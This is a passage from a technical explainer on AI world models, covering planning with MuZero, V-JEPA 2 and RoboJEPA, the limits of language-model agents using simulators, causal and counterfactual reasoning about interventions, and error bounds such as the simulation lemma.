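Suppose there are two moves, and the search has tried move A eight times, with an average value of 0.6, and move B once, with a value of 0.5. The policy gives A 70% and B 30%. Move A scores 0.6 + 1.25 × 0.7 × 3/9 = 0.89, and move B scores 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.3 × 3/2 = 1.06. The next simulation tries B, although A has the higher average so far, because one try is weak evidence of B's value. If B's values stay low, its bonus will shrink as its n rises, and the search will return to A.

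When a simulation reaches an untried action, the model predicts the new state and its value. MuZero adds this value to the rewards predicted along the path, all discounted, and updates the average value of each action on that path. After 800 simulations in board games, or 50 in Atari video games, it chooses an action according to how often the search tried each one. It also trains the policy to match those frequencies, so the policy gradually learns to suggest the actions a search would favor, and later searches start from better suggestions.

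MuZero matched AlphaZero, its superhuman predecessor, at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, even though only AlphaZero was given the rules. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, against 1,920% for the best earlier agent, which did not plan. Extra search helped much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, the trained agent kept improving as its thinking time rose from 0.1 seconds to 10, and it kept pace with a search that used the true rules. In Atari, the gains were slight and stopped at about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect the model was less accurate there. The agent also played Atari well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy alone.

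### Planning towards a picture of the goal

A robot in a kitchen doesn't get a score as it would in a game, but its task can be specified by giving the planner a picture of the finished result. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) used this method in *V-JEPA 2*, with a world model built on LeCun's principle of predicting abstract codes instead of pixels. They trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video and then froze it. On top of it they trained a predictor with about 300 million parameters, using less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings that had no labels for the task or for success.

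To plan, the system encodes the current camera image and the goal image into grids of numbers called features. It then uses the cross-entropy method to search for the actions whose predicted outcome has features closest to the goal's, measured by the sum of absolute differences. The robot carries out the first action, which can move its gripper by up to about 13 centimetres, and then the system plans again.

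Assran and colleagues tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a policy that imitates demonstrations and had learned from far more robot data. On average, the robot grasped a cup in 65% of trials, compared with 15% for Octo, and a box in 25%, compared with 0%. It picked up a cup and put it elsewhere in 80% of trials, compared with 15% for Octo, and did the same with a box in 65%, compared with 10%.

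Predicting features also takes much less computation than generating video. The researchers ran the same kind of search with Cosmos, NVIDIA's video generator, on the same graphics card. Cosmos took four minutes to score 800 candidates for each action, while V-JEPA 2 scored 8,000 in 16 seconds, about 150 times faster per candidate. A pick-and-place attempt takes 18 actions, so planning one takes nearly five minutes with V-JEPA 2 and more than an hour with Cosmos. Cosmos also failed every pick-and-place trial. However, the researchers adapted Cosmos themselves and knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it, so it might do better if its own developers tuned it.

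These results depended on considerable help from the researchers. The planner looked only one action ahead when the team compared it with Cosmos, and for pick-and-place it received two intermediate pictures, showing the robot holding the object and then the object near its destination. Without those, a planner that always moves closer to the final picture can get stuck. If that picture shows the arm raised, the planner won't reach down for a cup, because doing so would move the arm away from its position in the picture. The model also has to infer from the image which way the robot's axes point, so the researchers tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked.

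In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) removed the intermediate pictures and gave the model only one picture of the final state. Their largest model has 8 billion parameters and learned from 23 datasets covering 12 types of robot. The table compares its success rates on a real arm with those of two policies that follow written instructions.

| System | Grasp | Lift an object | Pick and place |
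|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| π0-FAST (trained policy) | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 (trained policy) | 5% | 0% | 53% |

The planner did better than the policies on the two simpler tasks and worse on the hardest. Zholus and colleagues suspect that the policies failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in their training data, a problem avoided by giving the goal as a picture. They don't consider the comparison fair, since the systems were trained differently and received their goals in different forms. Even with several GPUs running at once, the planner took several seconds to produce each multi-step plan.

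Longer plans also required training on longer predictions. In a simulated kitchen, the researchers placed an appliance between the arm and its target. When models were trained to predict two steps ahead from their own outputs, the larger ones did not clearly perform better. When the final phase of training extended these predictions to ten steps, the larger models learned to get the arm round the obstacle, while the smaller ones left it stuck on the wrong side.

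How the code represents a scene also affects planning. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) organises its predictions around objects instead of image patches. When planning towards a goal picture, it succeeded in 86.1% of robot-arm tasks in the REALM test environment, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of Assran's model. Replacing only V-JEPA 2.1's predictor raised its success rate to 58.3%, so the improvement came partly from better prediction and partly from the new representation.

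### Making the search faster

V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose each action, even with plans of only one step, which is too slow for tasks such as catching a falling glass. Longer plans take more computation because every candidate needs a step-by-step rollout. With N candidates per round, I rounds and a horizon of H steps, the cross-entropy method needs about N × I × H predictions. Zhang and colleagues remove the factor H by using a model that predicts the final state of a complete action sequence directly from the present observation, without predicting intermediate states. A second network takes H further steps to propose a promising starting plan, so the total is about N × I + H predictions. A search with PlaNet's settings would need roughly 10,000 predictions instead of 120,000.

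On four simulated tasks, such as pushing a T-shaped block into position, this planner took 11 milliseconds per plan and succeeded 96.5% of the time. LeWM, a comparable world model that uses ordinary rollouts, took 730 milliseconds and succeeded 82% of the time. The best rival methods also reached about 96%, so the advance is in speed. *WA-JEPA* (2026) extends the idea by repeatedly improving one proposed plan instead of scoring many, and reports 96% success on the block-pushing task and 100% on two others.

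Scoring only the final state gives the same score to two plans that end in the same place, even if one knocks something over on the way. These success rates don't capture that problem.

### Language-model agents with a simulator

An agent that works on websites could plan in much the same way. Before clicking "Cancel order", it could use a text world model such as Qwen-AgentWorld to predict the page that would follow each of several possible clicks, then choose the click that seems to bring the task closest to completion. It could also use these predictions to check whether an action is safe before taking it, if the action can't be undone. But the world model has to generate a whole response for each prediction, so the agent can compare a handful of futures at most, not thousands. The agent also has to judge for itself how close each predicted page is to the goal, because the prediction doesn't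 include a measure of that distance.

Language models may be bad at using predictions even when the predictions are right. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families that can read images as well as text. The models acted as agents in four environments: FrozenLake, in which the agent crosses a grid without falling through the ice; Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes; navigation through a house; and object handling with a robot arm. The researchers gave the agent a simulator that was an exact copy of the environment, where it could try an action without consequences. The simulator's predictions were therefore correct, and any failure to benefit came from how the agent used them.

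Each agent played under three conditions: without the simulator, with the option of using it, and with instructions to simulate every action before taking it. The table shows success rates for six of the models and the average for all nine.

| Agent | Episodes with at least one call, when optional | No simulator | Optional | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
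| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% | 24% |
| Average of all nine | 42% | 37% | 33% | 22% |

Optional access to the simulator made six of the nine agents worse, left one unchanged and improved two by a point or two. Frequent use didn't help Llama 4 Maverick, which called the simulator in almost every episode and lost eight points. The researchers also gave the models questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator. GPT-5 never called it, and GPT-4o called it for 0.2% of questions. Accuracy hardly changed for any model.

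Qian and colleagues examined 60 cases by hand to find out what went wrong, and had GPT-4o classify the rest. GPT-4o's main explanation matched theirs in 82% of the cases they had examined. In the four environments, agents often kept simulating and re-planning without acting, or misread the simulator's output. With image questions, agents tended to request a vague scene, and the ambiguous result confused them further. Many used the simulator to confirm a single guess, and if the guess was wrong, a plausible picture of it made the error harder to correct. Overall, the researchers estimate that agents misused about 15% of the predictions they received.

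The results under forced use probably overstate the harm of simulation. In the study, each episode allowed 15 turns, and a simulated action used up a turn just as a real one did. When GPT-4o-mini had to simulate, it spent about 12 of its 14 turns doing so, which left about two real moves. Its fall from 27% to 4% may therefore be due as much to lost turns as to poor judgement. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and none of the tasks involved a website or a computer desktop, where the benefits and drawbacks of simulation could differ.

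The one clear exception was FrozenLake, where GPT-5 succeeded in 77% of episodes without the simulator, 89% with optional access and 91% when it had to simulate. Foresight ought to help in this game because it is short enough to leave turns to spare and one wrong step can ruin an attempt.

Foresight also helped the robots in the work of 2025 and 2026 described above, even though their models were far less accurate. The difference is that in V-JEPA 2, RoboJEPA and Fast-JEPA, a fixed program decides how the model is used, not the agent. The program calls the model before every action, compares many candidates on one numerical scale and takes the best. Qian's team proposes a similar remedy for language models, in which an agent would put forward several hypotheses, simulate each and choose between them, instead of checking the one it already favours. They also suggest training agents to use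 simulators, with rewards for well-timed and varied queries.

### Planning compared with a trained policy

A trained policy needs little computation to choose an action. DreamerV3 makes one pass through its networks per action, while PlaNet makes 120,000 predictions. Most of the policy's computation happens during training, and the agent benefits from it in every later action. A planner repeats its search for each action, so its total computation keeps growing as the agent operates. This may no longer matter for simple simulated tasks, where a plan can take 11 milliseconds, but it still matters when a real robot plans with an 8-billion-parameter model.

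Planning has the advantage when goals change. RoboJEPA needs only a new goal picture to take on a new task, whereas a policy trained in imagination usually needs more practice. Zhang and colleagues tested this by moving or switching the target during an attempt, without retraining, and counted planning time against the agent. Success averaged 74%, compared with 96.5% for fixed goals under less strict criteria. However, PlaNet can only pursue rewards that its model has learned to predict, and RoboJEPA needs someone to supply the goal picture. Zholus and colleagues made their goal pictures by moving the robot through a preset motion and placing the object by hand, which would be impractical in a home.

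The two methods also expose an agent to the model's errors in different ways. A policy keeps any mistakes it learned from the model, but it is fixed before it is used, so its developers can first test it thoroughly in the real world. A planner produces new behaviour in each situation, including situations that nobody has tested. Wang and colleagues point out that the plans it searches through determine which parts of the model matter. A model that is accurate for ordinary driving may be wrong about the odd manoeuvres that a search through thousands of candidates will consider. Zhang and colleagues can guarantee that their search never makes a plan's predicted result worse, but they note that the real result may not improve.

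Many designs now combine the two. MuZero uses a policy to guide its search, and Fast-JEPA similarly uses a network to propose a first plan. Assran and colleagues suggest training a policy in imagination to give V-JEPA 2 a better starting point. A good first proposal saves computing time and may also keep the search close to behaviour in the model's training data.

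## Three kinds of what-if question: prediction, intervention and counterfactual

To compare imagined futures, a planner has to predict what each available action would lead to. Someone reviewing an accident wants to know what would have happened if the driver had braked sooner. A world model that answers the first kind of question well may be unable to answer the second, however much data it has learned from.

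The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged such questions in a causal hierarchy of three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. Complete knowledge at one level is generally not enough to answer questions at the next. An equation for how the world changes makes the levels precise:

next state = F(state, action, disturbance)

F is the mechanism that turns causes into results. The disturbance is anything that affects the result without the agent observing it, such as a gust of wind or a worn motor. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) uses this equation to define three queries, which are shown here for a boat in water with a hidden current:

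- A prediction asks what is likely to happen next, given the present state and the way skippers normally behave: P(next state | state).
- An intervention asks what would happen if someone imposed a particular action a′: P(next state | state, do(action = a′)). The answer averages over all the currents the boat might meet.
- A counterfactual asks about a trip that has already taken place. The skipper took action a and the boat ended up somewhere. The question is where it would have ended up under a′ in the very same current: F(state, a′, same disturbance).

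The planners described so far evaluate interventions. The warehouse cart, for instance, averaged over the forklift's possible positions. After the agent has acted, counterfactuals can show whether a failure came from a bad decision or bad luck, or which command would have worked.

### Seeing an action and taking it

A world model often learns from recordings of someone else's actions, and that person may have known things the recordings don't show. Suppose a hidden current is equally likely to help or hinder a boat, and the current alone decides whether the boat arrives early (+1) or late (−1). The skipper can feel the current and raises a flag on 90% of trips with a helpful current and 10% of the others. A model trained on these trips will predict an average result of +0.8 when the flag is up and −0.8 when it is down. Those predictions are correct for trips with this skipper. But an agent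 that raised the flag to arrive early would gain nothing, because the flag doesn't affect the current or the boat.

Here a hidden cause influences both the action and the outcome, which statisticians call confounding. The numbers follow a counterexample in *Counterfactual World Models*. Recording more trips with the same skipper wouldn't help, because the records already include plenty of trips with and without the flag.

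The same paper gives conditions under which ordinary training does teach a model to predict the correct average result of an intervention. The recorded actions must depend only on what the model can also observe, plus independent random variation, and they must include the actions whose results the agent will need to predict. An autopilot that steers from the same camera images as the model, with some random exploration, meets both conditions. But if the autopilot never turns hard, its records provide no basis for predicting the result of a hard turn.

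DreamerV3 largely avoids confounding because it gathers its own experience and chooses actions based on the same latent state that its world model uses. Recordings of people are more prone to confounding. Dreamer 4's Minecraft model retains only the last few seconds of play, so if a contractor dug towards ore seen a minute earlier, the model lacks the information that guided the digging. From many such recordings, a model could learn that digging tends to uncover ore, when in fact the players dug where they had already seen some.

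*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a different mistake, which arises when a model starts to act. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. Recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. A sequence model, which predicts each item in a series from the earlier ones as language models do, correctly learns from these recordings that a prize always follows the opening of a box.

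Now the model has to choose for itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. The two calculations differ in a single term:

- seeing: P(prize | box 1) = sum over locations of P(prize | location, box 1) × P(location | box 1) = 1
- doing: P(prize | do(box 1)) = sum over locations of P(prize | location, box 1) × P(location) = 1/2

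When the expert opens box 1, the choice is evidence about the location, so P(location | box 1) is the right term. The model's own choice is random and gives no information about the location, so the probabilities should stay at one half each. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake of treating the model's own choice as evidence a delusion. They distinguish it from the ordinary confounding of observational data, though both arise from a hidden variable.

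Delusions can also grow over repeated choices. The researchers modelled an expert playing five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator that treats its own choices as the expert's will regard one play of machine 3 as six-to-one evidence that machine 3 is the best, rather than any one particular rival. A failure to pay is only three-to-one evidence against machine 3, so each time the imitator plays it and loses, the imitator's odds in favour of it double. Of three such imitators, two spent most of their 20 rounds on the wrong machine. Three others treated their own past choices as interventions, and all three were mostly playing the best machine by the end.

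The problem disappears if the observations reveal whatever the expert knew, because the action then adds no further evidence. When they don't, Ortega and colleagues recommend letting the model act during training and having an expert show what the expert would have done in the same position. This requires an expert to be available during training. They wrote that getting the same result from recordings alone was an open problem.

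### Rerunning an event

Answering a counterfactual question requires a structural causal model, which is a set of equations like the one above, one for each variable, together with independent random disturbances that enter them. An intervention replaces one equation, such as the skipper's rule for setting the throttle, and leaves the others unchanged. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) shows that any environment with hidden states can be written in this form, with deterministic equations and all the randomness in the disturbances.

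Suppose a world model predicts that in a given time a boat will travel 10 metres at full throttle and 6 metres at half. The skipper chose full throttle, and the boat went only 7 metres. How far would it have gone at half throttle? The standard method has three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the disturbance from what happened. The boat fell 3 metres short, which suggests that an opposing current carried it back 3 metres.
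2. Action: set the throttle to half and leave the current as it was.
3. Prediction: run the equation again. The boat travels 6 − 3 = 3 metres.

The answer to the corresponding intervention question is 6 metres, the average over all the currents the boat might have met. The counterfactual answer is lower because it uses evidence from the trip.

But perhaps there was no current, and a damaged propeller was delivering 70% of the command. In the abduction step we then infer the damage, and at half throttle the boat would have travelled 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 metres. Both explanations fit the observed 7 metres, but the same three steps give different answers because the two explanations use different equations.

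### Why recordings cannot settle the answer

It is natural to hope that a better world model, trained on enough trips, would learn which equation is right. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that this fails in general, whatever the amount of data and the size of the model. The argument runs as follows:

1. Each recorded event shows the outcome of one action. Nobody can go back and take the other action under the same disturbance.
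2. Recordings can therefore reveal, at most, how the outcomes are distributed under each action separately.
3. Two mechanisms can agree on all of those distributions and still disagree about which outcome under a′ belongs with a given outcome under a.
4. A method that learns only from recordings must respond identically to both mechanisms, so it cannot be right about both.

The third premise is surprising, but a small example establishes it. Let U be a hidden number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and let Y(a) be the outcome under action a. In both worlds Y(a) = U, but Y(a′) = U in the first world and 1 − U in the second. U could be the state of the tide, and the two actions could be two channels. In the first world, a tide that helps in one channel helps equally in the other, while in the second it hinders there by the same amount.

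In both worlds, the outcomes of a million recorded trips through each channel will spread evenly between 0 and 1. Yet after a trip through channel a with outcome 0.9, the counterfactual outcome for channel a′ is 0.9 in one world and 0.1 in the other. The safest guess is 0.5, which is off by 0.4 either way. Always guessing 0.5 gives a mean squared error of 1/12, and the paper proves that no method can guarantee less. Since 1/12 is also the variance of Y(a′), seeing the outcome of the trip through channel a does not improve the guarantee.

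A generative model turns random noise into an outcome, so it could perform abduction by working out which noise would have produced the observed outcome. It could then reuse that noise with the other action. The result depends on how the noise for one action corresponds to the noise for another, which training doesn't determine. A developer could reverse the noise scale for half throttle, so that 0.9 produces what 0.1 produced before, and leave the full-throttle scale alone. Every prediction about recorded data would stay the same, but the counterfactuals would change. A perfect score on recorded data therefore doesn't show whether the model's counterfactuals are right.

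The boat's recordings may help identify the kind of disturbance. Currents scatter the distances equally at any throttle setting, while propellers with varying amounts of damage scatter them more at full throttle than at half. If the scatter changes with the action, the disturbance probably isn't a simple push. Equal scatter doesn't show that it is one, though, because U and 1 − U are equally scattered.

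The result applies to data in which each event occurs once and the disturbance is random. In a puzzle with no hidden randomness, an accurate model for interventions also answers counterfactuals, because there is no disturbance to infer. A simulator that can be rewound can answer them too, since it can replay the same event with a different action. In all other cases, the link between the outcomes of different actions has to come from an assumption about how the world works.

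### Earlier ways to supply the link

Buesing and colleagues supplied the link by giving their system the true rules of the environment. They wanted to use recordings of one policy to estimate how well a new one would perform. A common approach is to reweight the recorded episodes, as learning algorithms do with results from an outdated policy, but this fails if the two policies behave very differently. Another is to run the new policy in situations invented by a world model, but any errors in those situations carry over into the estimate. Counterfactual policy evaluation instead infers the hidden circumstances of each recorded episode and reruns that episode with the new policy.

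They tested this on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, with three boxes on a 10 × 10 grid. At every step the game hid each square's contents with 90% probability, so the agent had to infer the layout over successive steps. The recordings came from an agent that moved at random. The system was given the rules of movement and reward, and had to learn only what the starting layouts look like.

When a network generated layouts from scratch, many of the puzzles had no solution, and its estimates of the policies' scores were poor. Inferring the layouts from complete 50-step recordings gave accurate estimates, and accuracy improved with the length of the recording. Reweighting had a relative error above 80% for all three policies tested. In a second experiment, policies trained on the inferred layouts also did better than policies trained on layouts generated from scratch.

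This success is consistent with the impossibility result because the rules were known and the only hidden circumstance was the layout, which stays the same whatever the agent does. Buesing and colleagues acknowledge that their training relied on seeing the true layouts, and that poor inference could be misleading. For example, a system might attribute a failure to the agent's action when the environment caused it, and so overestimate how well other actions would have worked.

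Their mathematics also shows that if the model is right about every intervention, the average of its counterfactual answers over all recorded episodes equals the ordinary interventional average, so mistakes about individual episodes cancel out. A wrong link is therefore tolerable for estimating a policy's average score, but not for identifying which particular episodes would have gone better.

Counterfactuals about individual episodes rely on assumptions like the one in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019), which models outcomes that fall into categories. Each possible outcome gets a score, which is the logarithm of its probability plus a random number from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and the outcome with the highest score occurs. To answer a counterfactual, one keeps random numbers that fit what happened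 and changes the probabilities to those under the new action. The result can then switch to another outcome only if the new action multiplies that outcome's probability by a larger factor than it multiplies the probability of the outcome that occurred.

Suppose 60% of patients survive on drug A and 80% on drug B, and a particular patient survived on A. The Gumbel model implies that this patient would also have survived on B. That seems sensible, but separate trials of the two drugs can't confirm it. The same percentages would arise if B killed one in three of the people who would survive on A and saved everyone who would die on A. Choosing between these explanations requires medical knowledge.

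### Correcting the model with what happened

*Counterfactual World Models* draws its assumption from physics. The paper's method takes the observed outcome and adds the difference that the world model predicts between the two actions:

estimated outcome under a′ = observed outcome + model(state, a′) − model(state, a)

For the boat, this gives 7 + 6 − 10 = 3 metres. The gap between observation and prediction includes the effect of the current, and the model predicts the effect of the throttle. The method needs two ordinary predictions from a world model and no further training. Errors that affect both predictions equally cancel out. Control engineers have long reused prediction errors in similar ways, usually with hand-written equations. The paper's contribution is to work out when this is justified for a model learned from images.

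The central assumption is that the action and the disturbance act as separate forces. For example, an engine and a current both push a boat, but opening the throttle doesn't strengthen the current. If their effects add together, the method is exact, and it is the only rule that is exact in every world of this kind.

In practice the two effects don't add exactly, because the engine moves the boat to where the current may be different. The error is small over short times. If a step lasts h seconds, the engine and the current each move the boat by a distance roughly proportional to h, but the engine's influence on the current's effect is proportional to h². The paper proves that the average squared error is at most 4C²h⁴, where C measures the strength of such knock-on effects. The variance that the disturbance causes in the outcome shrinks more slowly, in proportion to h². Halving the length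 of a short step therefore cuts the unexplained share of that variance to about a quarter.

A matching lower bound shows that no other method with the same information can guarantee a faster improvement. These results concern worst cases and very short steps. An engineer can't tell from them whether a tenth of a second is short enough for a particular boat, because C depends on the system.

The researchers tested the method in simulators, where they could replay each event with the same disturbance but a different command. The world models received rendered images through existing pretrained image encoders. The table shows how much of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes each method explained (R²). A perfect method scores 100%, and always guessing the overall average scores zero. The "ideal without outcome" column shows the score of a predictor that knows the true simulator and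 the full starting state, but not what happened in the event. All rows use the MAE encoder.

| Task | World model alone | Ideal without outcome | World model plus correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand | 38.1% | 49.1% | 85.6% |
| Swinging a ball into a cup | 41.6% | 51.1% | 94.2% |
| Robot arm reaching | 44.8% | 50.0% | 95.7% |
| Carrying a glass of water | 42.1% | 50.6% | 94.8% |
| Underwater vehicle, 8,000 training episodes | 31.1% | 51.8% | 73.6% |
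| Underwater vehicle, 128,000 training episodes | 47.4% | 51.8% | 93.5% |

Across three encoders, the correction raised scores on the first four tasks from 38–46% to 86–96%. Scores fell to between −15% and 6% when the correction used the outcome of a different event, which shows that it relied on information about the particular event. The ideal predictor stayed near 50% because the researchers had set the disturbances to account for about half the variation. Gentler disturbances would have left less room for improvement.

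These figures also depend on a network, trained on labelled images, that converts image features into physical quantities such as joint angles. When the researchers applied the correction directly to the features, without the labels, scores on the first four tasks were between 73% and 94%.

More accurate counterfactuals also led to better choices in a test of hindsight planning. After one attempt, the planner had to find the command that would have reached a goal under the same disturbance. It succeeded in 35–69% of events with the correction and in 9–25% without it. A planner that had the true simulator but not the observed outcome succeeded in 14–23%. With two more tries at the same event, the corrected planner succeeded in 51–97%.

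How much the correction helps future decisions depends on whether the disturbance lasts. When a fault persisted over three steps, the correction raised the success rate from 4–25% to 11–51%. When a new disturbance arose at each step, it changed the rate by between −4 and +6 points. With no disturbance, it lowered the rate by 4–15 points when the planner carried the correction over to later steps. An agent that routinely applies such corrections may therefore do worse if it is only reacting to errors in its own model.

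### Where the correction fails

The damaged propeller breaks the assumption of separate forces because the damage scales the command. At half throttle, the correction gives 3 metres, which is still closer to the true 4.2 than the uncorrected prediction of 6. For half throttle in reverse, the model predicts −6 metres and the correction gives −6 − 3 = −9, but the damaged propeller would have moved the boat −4.2 metres. In this case the uncorrected prediction, which ignores the observed outcome, is closer.

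*Counterfactual World Models* measures this problem with an interaction ratio, which is the variance of the action's effect across disturbances divided by the variance of the outcome under the alternative action. With an otherwise perfect model, the correction helps if the ratio is below 1 and does harm if it is above 1. For the propeller, the ratio is (10 − 6)²/6², or 0.44, for half throttle forwards, and (10 + 6)²/6², or 7.1, for half throttle in reverse.

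With a fault that scaled the robot hand's commands, and commands drawn at random in both directions, the ratio was about 2. The world models' score fell to around −12% with the correction, compared with 41–42% without it. But the correction worked well when a hidden load pressed on the hand's palm, scoring 87–89%. A load adds its own force, even though it doesn't act through the motors.

Contact can also make the correction fail. When a robot pushes a block, a slight disturbance can decide whether the pusher touches the block at all. Even with perfect average predictions, the correction scored between −44% and 6% on the block's velocities, while predictions that ignored the outcome scored 20–39%. The method also weakens when a current varies sharply from place to place. For the boat, the interaction ratio rose from close to zero when the eddies were 1,000 boat lengths across to 0.08 at five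 lengths and 0.49 at 1.25.

The choice of measurements can matter as much as the physics. For the underwater vehicle, the correction is exact for the sine of the pitch angle but makes the prediction worse for the cosine, which is the same whether the nose points up or down. The correction also fails on raw pixels. Adding the difference between two predicted images to a photograph of the boat leaves a dark imprint where the boat was and a blurred copy where it should be. A world model that produces video would therefore need its frames converted into positions or angles before this correction could work.

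The counterfactuals an accident investigator most wants answered are among those the method handles worst, because collisions involve contact and the paper lists braking on ice among the disturbances that scale a command. The method also covers only one step at a time, whereas an accident may develop over many. All the evidence comes from simulators with disturbances that the researchers designed, mostly of the kind that suits the theory.

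Recordings also can't show in advance that the method is safe to use, because they don't reveal the interaction ratio. A large change in scatter can be a sign of trouble, as it might be for the propeller. Engineers can establish that the ratio is small only if they know where the disturbance enters, have a good simulator, or can try two actions while the same disturbance persists. The last option seems realistic for a worn motor or a steady current, but not for a gust of wind.

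### Other uses of the word "counterfactual"

Many researchers use "counterfactual" for any imagined alternative. The survey *World Models* describes a driving system that can "simulate counterfactual futures before committing to a trajectory". Nothing has happened yet at that point, so by Pearl's definitions these are questions about interventions.

The same is true of *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), which addresses a real weakness in how world models handle interventions. In a maze of identical corridors, turning left and turning right may lead to nearly identical images. A model trained to predict images can give the two actions almost the same latent state, although only one leads to the exit. Zhou and Zhang call this counterfactual collapse.

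Their remedy adds a training objective that draws imagined rollouts together if they lead to the same outcome and pushes them apart if they lead to different ones, even when they look alike. The success rate in the maze was 78.9%, compared with 67.3% for the best rival method. In a task that involved pushing a partly hidden object, it was 74.6%, compared with 65.1%. Leaving out the examples that look alike but end differently removed most of the improvement.

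They also propose a test that could be run on any world model before a planner relies on it. The test measures the probability that two rollouts with different outcomes are further apart in the model's latent space than two with the same outcome. A score of 50% is no better than chance. In the maze, the new model scored 86% and the best rival 70%. Across five rival methods, higher scores correlated strongly with more successful planning.

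However, Zhou and Zhang trained their model with outcome labels from the simulator's hidden state and didn't give the competing methods the same labels, so some of the improvement may come from this extra information. They don't claim to recover the underlying causal mechanism, and their model never infers a disturbance from an observed outcome.

A text prompt can change the circumstances in a running Genie 3 world, for example by making it rain, and the model then generates a new future. Such a prompt is at best an intervention on the environment, and only if the generated world responds to rain as a real one would. Google DeepMind presents these prompts as a way to explore counterfactual scenarios, but a counterfactual would keep the circumstances the same and change an action.

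A developer could produce a true counterfactual about the generated world by returning to an earlier frame, keeping the same random noise and pressing a different key, because the model itself is that world's mechanism. The result would not be a counterfactual about a real street that the scene imitates, because training does not make the same noise represent the same real circumstances under both actions.

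## What it takes for a world model to be accurate enough

Some counterfactuals stay out of a world model's reach however much data it learns from. Predicting the result of an action is a more tractable problem, and more data and better training can reduce the errors. How small the errors need to be depends on what the agent does with the predictions, and on which of four kinds of accuracy one has in mind:

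- Next-step error is the gap between the predicted next state and the real one, when the model starts from a real state.
- Rollout error is the gap after many steps, when the model has been working from its own predictions.
- Visual realism is the resemblance between generated images and real footage.
- Decision accuracy is how well the model preserves the differences between actions that determine which is best and which are safe.

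A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give an extreme example for next-step prediction. In their version of Connect Four, the board has seven columns, each 1,000 disks high, and the players keep dropping disks until it is full. A program that holds no information about the board and always gives every column the same probability would score almost perfectly. Because a column is rarely full, the program proposes only legal moves in more than 99% of positions.

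Visual realism can be similarly misleading. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* points out that a model that generates striking video may still lose track of hidden facts.

### How small errors grow

Suppose a model predicts the next state correctly 99% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and nothing later corrects them. The chance that a 100-step rollout contains no mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a 16-step rollout, the length DreamerV3 uses, it is about 85%. This compounding error is one reason to keep rollouts short and use a critic to estimate the rewards after that.

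Real systems can do better than this calculation suggests. For example, a model can get the path of a ball rolling into a bowl wrong and still correctly predict that the ball ends up at the bottom. They can also do worse, because the 99% applies to predictions from real states. When a model predicts from its own output, that output may be unlike anything in its training data.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) gave a transformer the first 50 positions of a simulated planet's orbit and had it generate the next 50. The early errors were small, but they grew so fast that the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. The researchers then added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to continue from slightly wrong inputs. With a moderate amount of noise, the generated orbits stayed close to the true ones.

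A result called the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in work on exploration, limits how much such errors can distort an estimate of value. Let every reward lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the model's expected reward is never off by more than e, and at each step the model assigns at most a share d of the probability to the wrong next states. Then for any policy,

|true value − value in the model| ≤ e/(1−g) + g·d/(1−g)²

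Since 1/(1−g) is the effective horizon, the second term grows roughly with the square of the horizon. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this is too pessimistic. The formula lets the model misplace a fresh share d at every step, and the running total soon exceeds all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead track the probability on which model and reality still agree, which after t steps is at least (1−d)ᵗ. Adding this up over time gives the exact worst case:

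|true value − value in the model| ≤ 1/(1−g) − (1−e)/(1−g(1−d))

The table applies both formulas to a model that predicts rewards perfectly (e = 0).

| Discount factor g | Probability misplaced per step | Highest possible value | Original bound | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |

A simple example shows how the error can reach 49.7 points. A machine earns one point per step forever, but the model wrongly gives it a 1% chance of breaking down for good at each step. The machine is worth 100 points in reality and about 50 in the model. The false breakdown risk has the same effect as discounting the future more heavily.

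An agent usually uses the model to choose a policy. Lobel and Parr note that the policy that is best in the model can fall short of the truly best one by up to twice the bound. In the middle row of the table, twice the bound is 99.5 points out of a possible 100, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Most models will do far better than this worst case. The lemma also requires an upper limit on the error in every state, including unvisited ones, and engineers can rarely supply one.

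### Errors that make no difference

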